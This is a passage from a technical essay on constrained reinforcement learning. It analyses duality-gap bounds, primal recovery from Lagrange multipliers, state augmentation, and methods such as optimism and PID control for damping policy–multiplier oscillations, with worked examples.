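The bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if ε is below 0.1/600, or about 0.00017. The network may then misplace at most 1/12,000 of its probability in the worst state. With γ = 0.999, the requirement is ten times stricter.

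Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the multipliers as fixed. The theorem uses the multipliers of a problem whose limit is tightened by ε/(1 − γ), so they depend on ε. In the first calculation the limit is tightened by 1. If the cost ranges from 0 to 1, no policy could meet the tightened limit and the multiplier would be infinite. Tighter limits require a smaller ε. If the cost is the share of time spent on some unwanted behaviour and the limit is 1%, then at γ = 0.99 the network needs an ε below 0.0001 for the theorem to give any finite bound.

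The room that some policy leaves under the limit caps the multipliers, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* uses this cap to bound the loss from a different restriction, where the policy sees only the last few observations instead of the full history. Let δ be the error that the shortened history introduces into returns and costs, and let ξ be the spare room under the original limit. If the designer tightens the limit by δ, so that every policy that meets it also meets the original one, the loss is at most

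δ + 2δ / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ)).

When γ = 0.99, discounted sums range from 0 to 100. With constraint slack ξ = 10 and error δ = 1, the bound is 26, even though the error is only 1% of that range. The bound goes to zero as the history grows longer and to infinity as the error approaches half the slack.

### Two bridges

Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a small grid. An agent has to get from the left side to a goal on the right by crossing one of two bridges. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest route uses a bridge marked unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The policy is a table with separate probabilities for the four moves in each square.

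They ran the training loop in two ways. The first used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the exact Lagrangian maximiser in each round, and the measured duality gap effectively vanished. The second took a single policy-gradient step per round, adjusting the probabilities slightly to increase the penalised reward. The gap then shrank more slowly, and their theory predicts that it only comes close to zero. Both agents learned to cross the safe bridge.

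They then made the table coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share one set of probabilities. The gap grew as the groups grew, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn a successful route. This supports the theorem's direction, in which a coarser parametrization gives a larger gap. It doesn't test the size of the bound, because they give no value of ε for any of the tables. A table this small is also very different from a neural network.

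The definition of ε also fits this experiment badly. Suppose two squares share their probabilities, and a policy goes left in one and right in the other. The closest shared policy is an even split, which is at distance 1 from the original policy in both squares. Merging just two squares can therefore raise ε from nearly 0 to 1. Merging many squares raises it only to 1.5, when the original policy uses all four moves within a group. The measured gap rose with coarseness, but after the first merge ε is already too large for the bound to be useful.

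### "Almost no price"

In the 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues, the section containing the bound is titled "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies". One NeurIPS reviewer thought this an exaggeration, because the discount factor is usually close to 1, so ε/(1 − γ) can be large, and because in practice networks rarely reach the accuracy that approximation theorems promise. After Paternain and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted that their measure of distance is less demanding than some alternatives, but still called the title "too good to be true" and objected that the measure takes the worst case over states.

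The complaint about the worst case is a serious one, because on a continuous state space no standard network is ε-universal for any ε below 1, however large it is. For example, a policy on a line might steer left up to some point and right beyond it. A standard network's output changes continuously with position, so it can't jump at that point. Just to one side or the other, its distance from the policy must be about 1.

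The first step of the proof weights the network's error in each state by how often the original policy visits that state, so the definition can use the average error over those visits instead of the maximum. A larger network can make the switch from left to right steeper, which shrinks its average error as long as the policy rarely visits the narrow strip where the switch happens. Using the average also explains why the gap in the bridge experiment could grow gradually. It doesn't change the factor 1/(1 − γ), and the agent with the bad state loses a third of its return under either definition.

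The paper also acknowledges that the networks people use for continuous actions usually aren't universal, because they output only the mean of a distribution, typically a Gaussian (bell curve), and sometimes its variance. If a robot should swerve sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half, a single bell curve can cover one of these peaks but not both, so its distance from the desired policy is about 1. Adding layers doesn't help, because the output is still a single bell curve. Constraints make this more of a concern, since the constrained optimum may have to mix two very different actions.

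*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* used a Gaussian policy with variance fixed at 0.5 in each direction. Such a policy is at distance 2, the maximum, from one that always makes the same move. It was trained to cross a 10-by-10 square with five obstacles and required to stay clear of each with 99.9% probability. After 40,000 iterations, it avoided all of them and was safer than required. Primal-dual training can evidently work well even when the bound is uninformative.

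A parametrization that is far from universal may still have no gap. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy is at distance 2 from any policy that spreads its probability smoothly, so the deterministic policies have the largest possible ε. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* nevertheless proves that their gap is zero if the environment is random enough and some deterministic policy strictly satisfies the constraint. Universality is therefore sufficient for a small gap but not necessary, and the size of the gap is unknown when universality fails.

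### How later papers use the bound

The reassuring phrase "almost no price to pay" was still in use after the reviewer's objection. It appears in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which extends constrained training from averages to measures of risk. The paper bases this conclusion on a proof that assumes an ε-universal parametrization and uses the 2019 result. Its bound multiplies ε/(1 − γ) by a constant G in place of the multipliers shown in the 2019 paper, so readers can't see that a tight constraint may make G enormous.

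Qi, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL*, go further and offer the bound as a proof that their algorithm converges. They train one network to assign chargers to electric buses and another to set each bus's charging power, aiming to minimise operating costs while limiting how far batteries are expected to fall below a 20% reserve. They write that, because the problem isn't convex, they establish convergence to the optimal solution by proving that the duality gap is approximately zero. In the proof, they state that their network is an ε-universal approximator, as the 2019 theorem requires, and then apply the theorem.

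The conclusion doesn't follow, because even a zero gap doesn't guarantee convergence. Convergence also depends on the step sizes and on how well each round optimises the policy, and noisy estimates add errors. The premise is also unsupported, since Qi and colleagues don't estimate ε for their networks.

The formula doesn't fit their problem either. Their objective is an undiscounted sum over one day, so γ would be 1 and the formula's 1/(1 − γ) term would make the bound infinite. A version for a fixed number of steps is easy to derive. The difference between the two policies' state-action distributions grows by at most ε per step, so over T steps the differences add up to at most εT(T + 1)/2. A day has 144 ten-minute steps, so the total is at most 10,440ε, or an average of 72.5ε per step. This average must still be multiplied by one plus the multiplier. Even before that multiplication, an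 ε of 0.01 would allow an error of more than 70% of the scale.

Qi and colleagues still got good results. A battery fell below the reserve on 0.8% of simulated days with 6 buses and 3 chargers, and on 1.1% with 20 buses and 10 chargers. The rates for a similar algorithm with a fixed penalty weight were 8.9% and 13.0%. Operating costs under Qi and colleagues' policies were within 1% of those of a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of prices, sunshine and travel times. It is less clear whether the policies met the constraint, because the paper reports how often shortfalls occurred and not the average shortfall that the constraint limits.

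Qi and colleagues analyse only the network that assigns chargers and say that analogous results hold for the charging-power network. The claim about the charging-power network is weaker, because each bus chooses its own charging power from its local state and the shared charger assignment. In the matching game of Chen and colleagues, independent choices create a positive gap. Two independent agents in that game can't get closer than a distance of about 0.83 to acting on a shared coin flip, so ε is at least that large regardless of the size of their networks. The buses might still coordinate through shared information such as electricity prices, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

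Chen and colleagues also worked out how a positive gap affects primal-dual training. In their convergence theorem, the bound on lost reward goes to zero with longer training, but the bound on constraint violations keeps a term proportional to the gap. For the matching game, if the strictly feasible policy is the one that randomises evenly, this term allows a combined shortfall of about 0.10 in the two safety totals, averaged over the policies met during training. Each total only has to reach 0.125. They also constructed a problem in which the primal-dual algorithm produces an infeasible policy every time.

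## Why a zero gap need not yield a usable policy

Solving the dual problem gives the optimal dual value and a multiplier, but a deployed system needs a policy. Finding a feasible, near-optimal policy from the optimal multiplier is called primal recovery. It can fail even when the duality gap is zero, because many policies may tie for the highest penalised reward at that multiplier, and most of them may violate the constraint or earn too little reward.

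### From the multiplier back to a policy

Let π⋆ be an optimal policy of the constrained problem and λ⋆ an optimal multiplier. Because π⋆ is feasible, its Lagrangian value at λ⋆ is at least its return, P⋆. If the gap is zero, the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ⋆ equals P⋆, so π⋆ is a maximiser. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) stress in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the converse is false, because a Lagrangian maximiser at λ⋆ need not be optimal, or even feasible.

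The Lagrangian value of π⋆ at λ⋆ is P⋆, so the penalty term λ⋆(C(π⋆) − d) must be zero. When λ⋆ is positive, a maximiser of the Lagrangian therefore solves the constrained problem only if its cost equals the limit d.

In the two-response example, where every p ties at λ⋆ = 1, only p = 0.2 passes this test. Any error in the trained estimate of the multiplier, however small, breaks the tie but gives a bad policy. The only maximiser always gives response A if the estimate is too low, such as λ = 0.999, and always gives response B if it is too high, such as λ = 1.001.

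### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct an example with three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. An agent in R₀ must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀.

The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R₀, so P⋆ is at most 1/3. An agent that picks each of its two available moves with probability 1/2 spends a third of its time in each region, so it is optimal.

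These constraints are minimum requirements, so each multiplier now rewards time in its region. Writing x₀, x₁ and x₂ for the shares of time, the Lagrangian is

x₀ + λ₁(x₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(x₂ − 1/3).

The agent cannot stay in R₀ for two steps in a row, so x₀ is at most 1/2. The maximiser depends on the multipliers as follows. The cases with λ₂ larger than λ₁ mirror the first two rows.

| Multipliers | Lagrangian maximiser | Time in R₀, R₁, R₂ |
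|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternates between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stays in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Returns to R₀ every other step | 1/2, any split of the rest |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Settles in R₁ or R₂ for good | 0, any split |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Any policy | Any achievable shares |

In the first two rows, the agent spends no time in R₂. In the third, even an equal split gives R₁ and R₂ only a quarter of the time each. In the fourth, the agent spends no time in R₀, where it earns its reward.

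Let m be the larger of the two multipliers. The best penalised reward per step, before subtracting the constant (λ₁ + λ₂)/3, is (1 + m)/2 if m is below 1 and m otherwise. It doesn't depend on the smaller multiplier, so raising that one to m only lowers the dual function. With both multipliers equal to m, the dual function is 1/2 − m/6 when m is below 1 and m/3 otherwise. Its minimum is therefore 1/3, reached when both multipliers equal 1.

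The gap is therefore zero, and the only optimal multipliers are (1, 1). But at these multipliers the agent receives the same penalised reward in every region, so every policy is a maximiser, including one that stays in R₁ forever. Finding the optimal policy among them is exactly as hard as the original problem. No other fixed weights do better, because none of the maximisers in the other rows is optimal.

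### Why ties are common

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that this example is not contrived. At least one maximiser at λ⋆ is always deterministic, but a constrained problem often has only randomised optimal policies, which are also maximisers at λ⋆. So whenever the constraint forces the agent to randomise, there are at least two maximisers, and any deterministic one does not solve the constrained problem.

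The plot of return against cost shows the same thing. With finitely many states and actions, the upper edge of the plotted policies consists of straight segments that meet at deterministic policies. A typical cost limit falls inside a segment, so the line of slope λ⋆ touches the whole segment, from a policy that breaks the limit at one end to one that is too cautious at the other. If the limit falls exactly at a corner, some multipliers do single out the right policy.

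Ties also put a kink in the dual function, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In the two-response example, the slope of g jumps from −0.8 to 0.2 at λ = 1. These slopes average to zero with weights of 1/5 and 4/5, which are the optimal policy's probabilities of giving A and B. One can therefore recover the policy from the dual problem, but only by combining several maximisers.

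### Keeping all the policies

The training loop finds these weights without any extra calculation. In the earlier run of the two-response example with step size 0.5, the loop soon repeats a pattern of one round with A and four with B. No single round has the optimal policy, but A appears in 20% of rounds, which is its optimal probability.

The same holds in general if each round finds an exact Lagrangian maximiser. Let v_k be the violation C(π_k) − d in round k. Each update raises the multiplier by at least ηv_k, so after K rounds

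average violation ≤ λ_K / (ηK).

As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation cannot remain above zero. Slater's condition keeps it bounded, because when the multiplier is very large, the policies that maximise the Lagrangian satisfy the constraint with slack, which brings the multiplier down again.

The average return is also close to optimal. By weak duality, a maximiser at λ_k has R(π_k) ≥ P⋆ + λ_k v_k. The update rule also gives

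λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k v_k + η²v_k².

Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and no violation exceeds B in absolute value. If we add these inequalities over all rounds, then since the last square cannot be negative, λ_k v_k must average at least −ηB²/2. The average return is therefore at least P⋆ − ηB²/2. In the example, B is 0.8 and the bound allows a loss of 0.16, although the repeating pattern loses nothing. With m constraints, each with violations of at most B, the same argument allows a loss of mηB²/2. The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues omits the factor m.

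A designer can store every policy from training and draw one at random for each run. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proves an error bound for such mixtures of classifiers, including non-convex classifiers. If each training round finds a classifier whose Lagrangian value is within ρ of the best, the mixture's error after T rounds is at most ρ plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

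The mixture's guarantee doesn't require a zero gap. For policies that a network can represent, the same argument gives an average return of at least D_θ − ηB²/2, where D_θ is the network's own dual value. If the network has a positive gap, a mixture can therefore achieve a higher return than any single feasible network. In the two-response example, a learner restricted to deterministic policies gets a return of 0 with a single policy and 0.2 with the mixture.

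The random draw must happen once per run, not at every step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues define the mixture by averaging the policies and state that drawing actions from this average gives the same long-run behaviour. If this means averaging action probabilities, the claim fails in their example. Consider a mixture that draws one of four policies at the start of each run. Two of them, drawn with probability 1/3 each, alternate between R₀ and R₁ and between R₀ and R₂. The other two, drawn with probability 1/6 each, stay in R₁ and in R₂. On average, the mixture spends a third of its time in each region, as required. But only one of the four policies, with weight 1/6, stays in R₁, so the averaged policy stays there with probability 1/6, when matching the mixture would take 1/2. The averaged policy therefore spends 5/11 of its time in R₀ and 3/11 in each of the other regions, which breaks both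 requirements.

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that, under mild conditions, there is a single policy with the same occupancy measure (state-action visit frequencies) as the mixture. This policy is easy to recover when it can be stored in a small table. With a large network, the visit frequencies are hard to estimate, and the network may not be able to represent that policy.

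Storage is the more obvious difficulty, since training can produce thousands of networks. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* reduces the number with a small linear program. It measures the objective and constraints for each stored model, then finds the mixing probabilities that give the best objective while keeping the average violations small. With m constraints, a corner solution has at most m + 1 nonzero probabilities. In the two-response example, that leaves the policy that always gives A, used with probability 0.2, and the policy that always gives B. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) uses the same procedure for neural networks.

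Even a small mixture may be unacceptable in deployment. Lu and colleagues object that a mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the draw, and that the policy drawn may violate it badly. If a designer draws once from the two-response mixture, there is a 20% chance of shipping a system that always gives response A, at five times the constraint's limit. Drawing again for every prompt avoids this, because it reproduces p = 0.2 exactly. In a task with many steps, however, drawing again for each run still means that some runs follow a policy that breaks the limit from start to finish.

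### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state augmentation, a way to switch between policies without storing each one. A single network takes both the current state and the current multipliers as input. During training, the multipliers are sampled along with the states instead of being adjusted in response to constraint violations. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then teach the network to maximise the penalised reward for each setting of the multipliers.

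They do so once the system is in use. Deployment starts with every multiplier at zero and repeats two steps indefinitely:

1. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps with the current multipliers.
2. Raise or lower each multiplier according to how far the agent fell short of its requirement, or exceeded it, during those steps.

The multipliers serve as a memory. In the monitoring problem, an agent could meet the requirements without randomness by repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, but it would have to remember which region it visited last and whether it had already stayed a step. A policy that sees only the current region can't do this. As long as λ₁ doesn't hit zero, it equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall in R₁, so the agent can use it to tell when it has neglected that region for too long.

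Their theorem assumes that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, that rewards are bounded, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run averages, and that the policy exactly maximises the Lagrangian at every multiplier. Under these assumptions, the agent's time averages satisfy all the constraints in the long run with probability one, and its expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of P⋆, up to the missing factor m.

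This guarantee applies to the trajectory as a whole and does not carry over to any single policy. In a simulation of the monitoring problem with 1,000 periods of ten steps, the agent's probability of staying in R₁ kept switching between 0 and 1 and never settled at the optimal value of 1/2. The agent still spent an average of one third of its time in R₁ over the whole run. Freezing the multipliers at any point would have left the agent with one of the bad policies.

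An ordinary primal-dual method has the same property, but it is harder to run in deployment because the network must keep learning. In a comparison on the same problem, λ₁ rose above 1 at about the 382,000th rollout, but the policy didn't respond until about the 390,000th. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, so the temporary shortfall was larger. A state-augmented policy has already learned what to do at each multiplier and can switch at once.

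Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested state augmentation on a 10-by-10 square, where an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs met the four requirements over 200,000 steps. The task had no separate reward to maximise, so it tested whether the method finds feasible trajectories but not whether they are near-optimal.

For a finite run, the inequality for the average violation is more useful than the theorem. If η = 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.2 after 1,000 periods, the average shortfall over those periods is at most 1.2/500, or 0.0024. If the multiplier is 1.2 after only ten periods, the bound is 0.24. A larger step size tightens the bound but increases the possible loss of reward, ηB²/2.

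*Saute RL* (2022), a paper on policies that must stay safe in every run, says it is unclear whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability one. The objection is reasonable because a trained network only approximates the maximisers that the theorem assumes. Even with exact maximisers, the probability-one guarantee covers only the average over an infinitely long run. In the two-response example, a state-augmented system that updates its multiplier once a day would give response A to everyone who asks on one day in five, and response B to everyone who asks on the other days.

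Other researchers have used the method where temporary violations matter less. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (2024) applies it to teams that must divide tasks among themselves. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies it to buildings that share a power grid, with up to 1,000 agents. Each building has its own policy and repeatedly compares its multiplier with those of its neighbours until they roughly agree. The buildings met both the grid's capacity limit and their demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centralised controller's. Without this communication, they stayed within the limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely.

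The matching game's positive gap doesn't arise here, because the buildings don't affect one another's states and the total reward and cost are sums over the buildings. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also constrain only long-run averages, and they consider brief spikes acceptable when managing a shared resource.

### When one trained model is nearly feasible

Practitioners usually deploy the final network instead of a mixture, and it often works well. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) offer an explanation of why this works in supervised learning in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*. They bound how much a Lagrangian solution can violate the constraints when the network can represent a rich set of functions.

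Their experiment uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicts whether a person will reoffend, and the constraints limit how much its predictions may change, on average, when the person's recorded gender or race changes and nothing else does. After accuracy had levelled off, the network violated each constraint, with one exception, in 30–45% of iterations. It violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually have produced an infeasible model.

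These percentages don't show how large the violations were. Elenter and colleagues compared the final network with a predictor that draws one of the stored networks at random for each prediction. The two had similar accuracy and constraint violations. Both were slightly less accurate than a network trained without constraints, and their predictions depended less on gender and race.

Their theorem treats the network's problem as a restricted version of a problem over all functions in a convex set. The objective is now a loss to minimise, and the theorem makes four main assumptions:

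- *Convex losses.* The losses are convex in the model's predictions, though not in its weights, and a small change in predictions changes each loss by at most M times as much. The objective is also strongly convex, so its graph curves upward at least as much as some parabola in every direction.
- *A stricter Slater's condition.* Some function satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and does so by more than the Lagrangian solutions themselves.
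- *A rich parametrization.* For every function in the set, the network can represent one within a distance ν, measured as a root mean square over inputs.
- *A curved dual function.* Between the network's optimal multipliers and those of the unrestricted problem, the curvature of the dual function lies between two positive numbers, μ and β.

In function space, strong convexity makes the Lagrangian's minimizer unique. If two different functions both minimized it, their average would have a lower value, which is a contradiction. The single minimizer at the optimal multiplier is therefore also the constrained optimum. Primal recovery works in this unrestricted problem, and the remaining question is how much the network's restrictions affect it.

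The distance between the constraint values of the network's Lagrangian solution and those of the constrained optimum is at most

(1 + √(β/μ)) √(2βMν(1 + λ)),

where λ is the sum of the network's optimal multipliers. Since the constrained optimum is feasible, this also bounds the violation. The bound applies to every Lagrangian solution the network has at that multiplier, so training may return any of them.

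At a fixed multiplier, the network can bring the Lagrangian within Mν(1 + λ) of its unrestricted minimum. The square root arises because the Lagrangian curves like a parabola near that minimum, so a solution with a small error in value can be much farther from the minimizer, up to a distance proportional to the square root of that error. The network's optimal multipliers also differ from the unrestricted ones, and the curvature of the dual function limits this difference in the same way.

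Making the bound ten times smaller therefore requires ν to be 100 times smaller. If M, μ, β and λ are all 1, the bound is 4√ν, which is 0.4 when ν is 0.01 and 0.04 when ν is 0.0001. The COMPAS experiment allowed an average change in predictions of only 0.001. With these constants, ν would have to be about 0.00000006 for the bound to be that small. Elenter and colleagues don't estimate ν for their network, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for this experiment.

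The experiment supports the predicted direction. Compressing the input data into fewer dimensions, which restricts the functions the network can represent, increased the largest constraint violations. The least restricted model had violations up to ten times smaller than the most restricted one, so a richer network also made the constraints easier to satisfy.

Some of the assumptions are hard to check in advance. To derive the curvature of the dual function, Elenter and colleagues assume that the losses are smooth and that the constraints' derivatives at the optimum are linearly independent. They acknowledge that the second condition is not straightforward to satisfy. They also prove a version of their result for the best multiplier met during training, which adds terms under the square root for the step size and inexact optimisation. Neither version specifically covers the last iterate,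 although the experiment suggests that the last iterate can work well.

### Why reinforcement learning lacks this curvature

In plain reinforcement learning, the return and the cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the Lagrangian is too. If two policies tie for the best Lagrangian value at some multiplier, a mixture of their occupancy measures has the same value. Strong convexity would rule out such a tie, because the mixture would be strictly better than either policy.

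The two-response example also violates both halves of the assumption about the dual function. Its dual function is two straight lines, so no positive μ exists, and the lines meet in a kink, so no finite β exists. A richer set of policies doesn't help, because always giving response A remains a maximiser at λ = 1 on every grid and exceeds the limit by 0.8. The theorem of Elenter and colleagues therefore can't justify deploying the final policy of a constrained reinforcement learning run.

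A designer can add the missing curvature by rewarding the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) shows that the maximiser is then unique and that a near-optimal multiplier gives a policy whose constraint violation is bounded. Lu and colleagues prove such a bound without assuming that a run can start in any state. If the dual value is within Δ of its minimum and the entropy bonus has weight τ, the violation is at most of order √(Δ/τ). The bonus also pulls the policy away from the original optimum, which lowers the return by an amount of order τ. Fine-tuning of language models usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, which similarly makes the maximiser unique.

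## Why policies and multipliers oscillate in training

In the two-response example, a loop that finds the exact Lagrangian maximiser in every round jumps between always giving A and always giving B. Neural network training changes the policy only slightly in each round, but the policy and the multiplier can still circle the solution without reaching it, even when the duality gap is zero.

### Circling the solution

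Suppose that in each round p takes a small step in the direction that raises the Lagrangian, while λ takes a step in the direction that lowers it. Both steps use the same step size η. The solution is p = 0.2 and λ = 1, so let x = p − 0.2 and y = λ − 1 be the two errors. The Lagrangian is then 0.2 − xy, and the updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

A multiplier that is too high lowers p, and a p that is too high raises the multiplier. Each error changes only in response to the other, so nothing pulls either of them back to zero. If we plot x against y, every step is at right angles to the line from the solution to the current point. The pair therefore goes round the solution and drifts slightly outward:

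(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the same problem, with xy as the objective, to show that simultaneous gradient steps diverge at any step size.

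In the example, p can't fall below zero, which eventually stops the oscillations from growing. Starting from p = 0.3 and λ = 1, p first hits zero after about 150 steps. From then on, p cycles between 0 and about 0.43, and λ between about 0.78 and 1.25. Each cycle takes about 65 steps, and the policy exceeds the limit of 0.2 in roughly half of those steps. Updating p and λ in turn removes the outward drift, but both keep oscillating.

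The policy and multiplier oscillate here even though the gradients are exact, every value of p is allowed and the duality gap is zero. Oscillation during training is therefore not evidence of a duality gap.

### What a guarantee about averages covers

Over a full cycle, the multiplier returns to its starting value. It changes in proportion to the violation, so the violations over the cycle must add up to zero. The average of p is therefore 0.2, which is the optimum. Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods are about averages of this kind.

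*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a loop in which the policy takes one natural policy gradient step per round. Such a step measures the size of an update by the change in action probabilities, rather than the change in weights used by an ordinary gradient step. Paternain and colleagues had assumed that each round solves the policy problem almost completely. Ding and colleagues show that one step per round is enough, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy.

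Their strongest result is for tabular softmax policies, which have a separate adjustable score for every action in every state. If Slater's condition holds, then after T rounds the average loss of return and the average constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T, however many states and actions there are. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, or sixteen times as many sampled runs if the algorithm has to estimate its gradients from them.

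The theorem averages the violations first and discards negative values afterwards, so a policy far under the limit in one round can offset one far over it in another. The endless cycle in the example has an average violation of zero. The guarantee is useful to a designer who deploys a mixture of the policies from training, but it doesn't cover the final policy.

Ding and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and to general smooth parametrizations, which include many neural networks. In both cases, the bound includes an extra error term for what the parametrization cannot represent, and longer training doesn't remove it.

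An older approach changes the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly converged before the multiplier changes again. Its convergence proofs apply only as training time goes to infinity. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the policy may violate the constraint over many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

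### Getting the last policy to converge

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the last iterate converges for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same time with the same step size.

The first method adds the missing curvature through regularisation. The policy receives an entropy bonus of weight τ, and the function that the multiplier minimises gains a term τλ²/2, which discourages large multipliers. The regularised problem has a single solution, and the last policy approaches it, but this solution differs from the original one. In the two-response example, the multiplier stops moving when the violation equals τλ, so p settles above the limit, at about 0.31 with τ = 0.1 and about 0.21 with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ gives a more accurate answer but less damping. A designer can compensate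 for the violation by tightening the limit in advance, and Ding and colleagues show that the last policy can then satisfy the original constraint exactly.

The second method, optimism, does not move the solution. Each update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. On a circular path the gradient keeps turning, so this correction tilts each step inward. In the example with η = 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks to about 0.61 times its starting value in 100 steps. Without optimism, it grows to 1.64 times its starting value.

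Moskovitz and colleagues also use optimistic gradients. In their motivating experiment, they trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the robot swung between walking normally and lying on the ground, and training often ended at one of these extremes. The learning curves looked smooth when averaged over several runs, which makes the oscillation easy to overlook. Averaging over rounds hides oscillation in the same way in the theorems.

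The four guarantees cover different policies:

| Method | What converges | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient primal-dual | Average return and average violation, at rate 1/√T | Tabular softmax; log-linear and smooth parametrizations up to an approximation error |
| Regularised policy gradient | Last policy, at a sublinear rate | Tabular; function approximation up to an error |
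| Optimistic policy gradient | Last policy, at a linear rate | Tabular |
| ReLOAD | Last occupancy measure, with no general rate | Every policy of a finite CMDP |

A linear rate means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, though here the factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1. The proof for ReLOAD assumes that training adjusts the occupancy measure directly, which makes the Lagrangian linear in each variable. Training a neural network adjusts its weights instead, and their relation to the occupancy measure is more complicated. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to neural networks, although Moskovitz and colleagues report that ReLOAD also converges in experiments with them.

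They also prove that optimism may fail if only the policy's update or only the multiplier's update uses it. This is inconvenient because a designer would prefer to change the multiplier's update without changing the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues change only the multiplier's update. They treat training as a control problem, with the multiplier as the control input and the cost limit as the target. The usual multiplier is the running total of past violations times a step size, which engineers call integral control. This multiplier keeps pushing the cost down until the total has fallen, by which time the cost is well below the limit.

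Their remedy adds a term proportional to the current violation. The multiplier becomes

λ = (accumulated part) + K_P × (current violation),

and in each round the accumulated part grows by K_I times the violation. At the solution the violation is zero, so the new term vanishes and the solution doesn't move.

In the two-response example, let the policy's step size be 0.1. Each round then multiplies the squared size of the swings, on average, by

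1 − 0.1 (K_P − K_I).

With K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 0, this is the earlier growth factor of 1.01. With K_P = 0.5 it is 0.96, and after 100 steps the distance from the solution is about 12% of its starting value.

The formula also shows why making only the multiplier's update optimistic doesn't stop the oscillation. An optimistic multiplier adds η times the latest change in the violation to its usual step. Apart from a delay of one round, this is proportional control with K_P = K_I. The two gains cancel in the formula, so the policy and multiplier circle the solution at an almost constant distance. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by making K_P much larger than K_I.

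For a general problem, training in continuous time can be modeled as an oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The curvature of the Lagrangian acts as friction, and the proportional term adds more. The two-response Lagrangian has no curvature in p, so its only friction comes from the proportional term. A third term responds to increases in the cost from one round to the next, so the multiplier can rise before the cost exceeds the limit. The method with all three terms is called PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control.

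### Evidence from simulated robots

In Safety Gym, robots move through an arena with randomly placed hazards, and touching a hazard adds cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who created the benchmark, published a comparison of algorithms in 2019. According to Stooke and colleagues' summary, simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as or better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a more complex method designed to stay near the limit after every update. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more kinds of robot, also ranked Lagrangian methods ahead of CPO and related methods on safety, although they had difficulty earning reward with robot arms.

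Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and found that the ordinary multiplier made the cost oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. In one run with a four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. λ likewise peaks a quarter of a turn after p on the circle in the two-response example. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried on the robot task, from 50 to 200.

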